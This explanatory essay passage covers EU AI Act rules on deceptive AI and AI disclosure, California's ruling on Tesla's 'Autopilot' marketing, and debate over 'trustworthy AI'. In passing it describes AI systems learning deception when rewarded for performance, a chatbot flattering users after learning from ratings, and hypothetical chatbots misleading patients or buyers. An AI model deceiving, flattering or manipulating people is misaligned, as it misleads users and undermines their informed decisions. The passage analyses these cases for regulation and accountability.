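Standards can acquire legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, the authorities presume that a maker who follows certain approved standards meets the corresponding requirements for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring and education. These standards are late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites the delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

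The Act's ban on deceptive techniques does not depend on those standards and has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban, in Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques.
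3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide differently from how they otherwise would have.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Either a system's objective or its effect is enough to trigger the ban. The Commission explains that the ban may cover systems that deceive people without any human intending them to, because a system can learn deceptive techniques by being rewarded for better performance. This is very close to the functional account. The wording about effects may go further and cover some honest errors. The guidelines exempt incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

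According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal for the Act referred only to subliminal techniques, and amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones.

The ban is much narrower in practice because it requires significant harm. A chatbot that used false claims to persuade a patient to give up cancer treatment could meet all four conditions. A navigation app that made a driver lose ten minutes and the price of a coffee would not, even if its maker had planned the detour. EU consumer law still applies to cases like the driver's. The Commission says that authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines. These can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

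The third condition is also hard to prove for one person, since nobody can observe what she would have decided without the deception. A regulator could instead compare groups of users, as researchers do in experiments, but would need access to the system. Under the amendments, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's AI Office becomes responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would include many popular chatbots. The office may order companies to give it access to their systems, explain them and preserve documents. It may also appoint outside experts. Investigators with these powers could look for evidence about training and instructions that outsiders usually lack.

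### The duty to disclose AI

Article 50(1) of the Act imposes a separate duty on providers of AI systems that interact directly with people. According to TrustArc, a compliance company, providers must design these systems so that people are informed that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm COBALT, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the duty has applied. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine for a breach at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

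Compliance with this duty depends only on disclosure, so a regulator does not have to show that the provider meant to pass a machine off as a person, or that anyone believed it was one. An inspector could start a conversation and see whether the notice appeared. RealityTest, the British benchmark of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI, would be only a partial check, because it tests only how a system responds when asked, while the provider's duty applies even if the user never asks.

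Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists chatbots, voice assistants, humanoid robots and AI agents among the systems covered, but notes that the Commission's guidelines exclude simple automation such as rule-based quick answers. A scripted program that posed as a person could therefore fall outside this duty, even though it would give its user the same false belief.

Disclosure also covers only one of the things a machine can mislead people about. The dealer's chatbot could open with "I am an AI assistant" and then deny the crash. The notice helps a customer decide whether to believe the chatbot mainly by reminding them to ask who runs it. Disclosure has drawbacks too. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, people cooperated less with partners they knew were bots. Lawmakers accept such drawbacks so that people can decide for themselves how to treat a machine.

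The 2026 amendments left the wording of both provisions unchanged. They gave providers of systems on the market before August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply with a related duty to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them.

### Tesla's "Autopilot"

A manufacturer can mislead people about a machine even when the machine itself does not deceive them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, brought a case of this kind against Tesla. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla began advertising driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in May 2021. Its marketing also described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although the cars could not drive themselves.

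The DMV filed its accusations in November 2023. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that the terms were misleading and broke state law. The DMV adopted those findings on 16 December. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect.

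Tesla's advertising, rather than anything the car did, gave buyers a false belief about what the car could do. The name "Autopilot" is also ambiguous. An aircraft's autopilot still needs a pilot to supervise it, so a buyer who knew this might read the name correctly, while another might expect a car that needs no driver. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the ruling, which places the name in a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

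A rule against misleading advertising doesn't need to require intent to deceive. The California Vehicle Code's *Section 11713* (2019), for example, forbids licence holders to publish statements that they know, or with reasonable care should know, are untrue or misleading. Applying it means judging what a statement is likely to convey and how much care the company took. Tesla objected that "not one single customer came forward", according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). A lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody was misled, since a driver who overtrusts her car may not find out until it fails. It also wouldn't settle whether the statement was misleading under a rule like Section 11713.

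The same article reports that Tesla could avoid the suspension either by dropping the name or by confirming that its cars could operate without a human actively monitoring them. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already renamed the other feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Four days before the DMV's confirmation, Tesla had sued to overturn the finding, arguing that the regulator had wrongly labelled it a false advertiser, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026).

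Buyers who went to court themselves had more difficulty. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Tesla customers in California to sue as a group, Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* attributes the decision to a lack of proof that all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The court did not decide that the statement was true. The two cases show why it matters what a rule requires people to prove, since the regulator could act on the advertisements themselves, but the buyers had to show who had seen them in order to sue together.

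### Who answers for a "trustworthy" machine

The computer scientists Lewis, Marsh and Pitt object to the phrase "trustworthy AI" and argue that the issue is "untrustworthy people". They say companies use the term "AI" to make fairly simple technology seem like a mind. For example, a call-centre company planned to watch home workers through webcams with an "artificial intelligence system", which they describe as pattern recognition and rule checking. They argue that once people see such a system as a separate party they can trust, its makers can disclaim responsibility when it fails by saying that it learned the behaviour by itself or that the user should have been paying attention.

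Lewis and colleagues' clearest case is the algorithm that assigned school-leavers' exam grades in the UK in 2020. The public blamed the algorithm, but it had almost certainly done what people had specified. Lewis and colleagues want the people behind a system to explain what it does, why, how, and why it does it that way, in terms the people affected can understand.

Lewis and colleagues do not think that telling people to stop trusting machines would help. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, one of the experts behind the UK principles of robotics, has argued that nobody can trust AI because trust exists only between peers who can make promises. Lewis and colleagues reply that people trust service dogs, which are not their peers and make no promises, and that people will trust machines too, regardless of what academics advise.

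The essay's examples show that makers can hide behind their machines, but not how often they do. The claim that a system does exactly what its creators made it do fits the exam algorithm better than a chatbot that learned from people's ratings to flatter them, since nobody may have wanted the flattery. Makers can still be responsible for it, and the EU's ban reflects this by applying to those who supply or use a system even when nobody intended the deception.

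Defenders of the phrase can answer that makers are more accountable when properties are specified. An inspector can show that a company's chatbot misled more buyers when a commission was at stake, whereas nobody can prove that the company broke a promise to be "trustworthy". Abeywickrama and colleagues take a similar view of responsibility, although their programme has "trustworthy" in its name. They write that people hold the human team and organisation behind a system accountable, that the vast majority of failures come from mistakes by that team or organisation, and that regulation should begin by mapping who is responsible for what.

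This reply is persuasive only if the specification does not quietly leave the hard part of the task to the user. The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" describes the car's ability more accurately than the old one did, but it also assumes that the driver will supervise. If her attention lapses after an hour without a mistake by the car, Tesla can point to the word "Supervised". Whether that is fair depends partly on whether ordinary drivers can stay alert enough to notice a fault and correct it in time. A maker could test this before selling the car. If most drivers in the trial failed, the maker would know that its safety case depended on something people could not do, and could no longer reasonably blame them.
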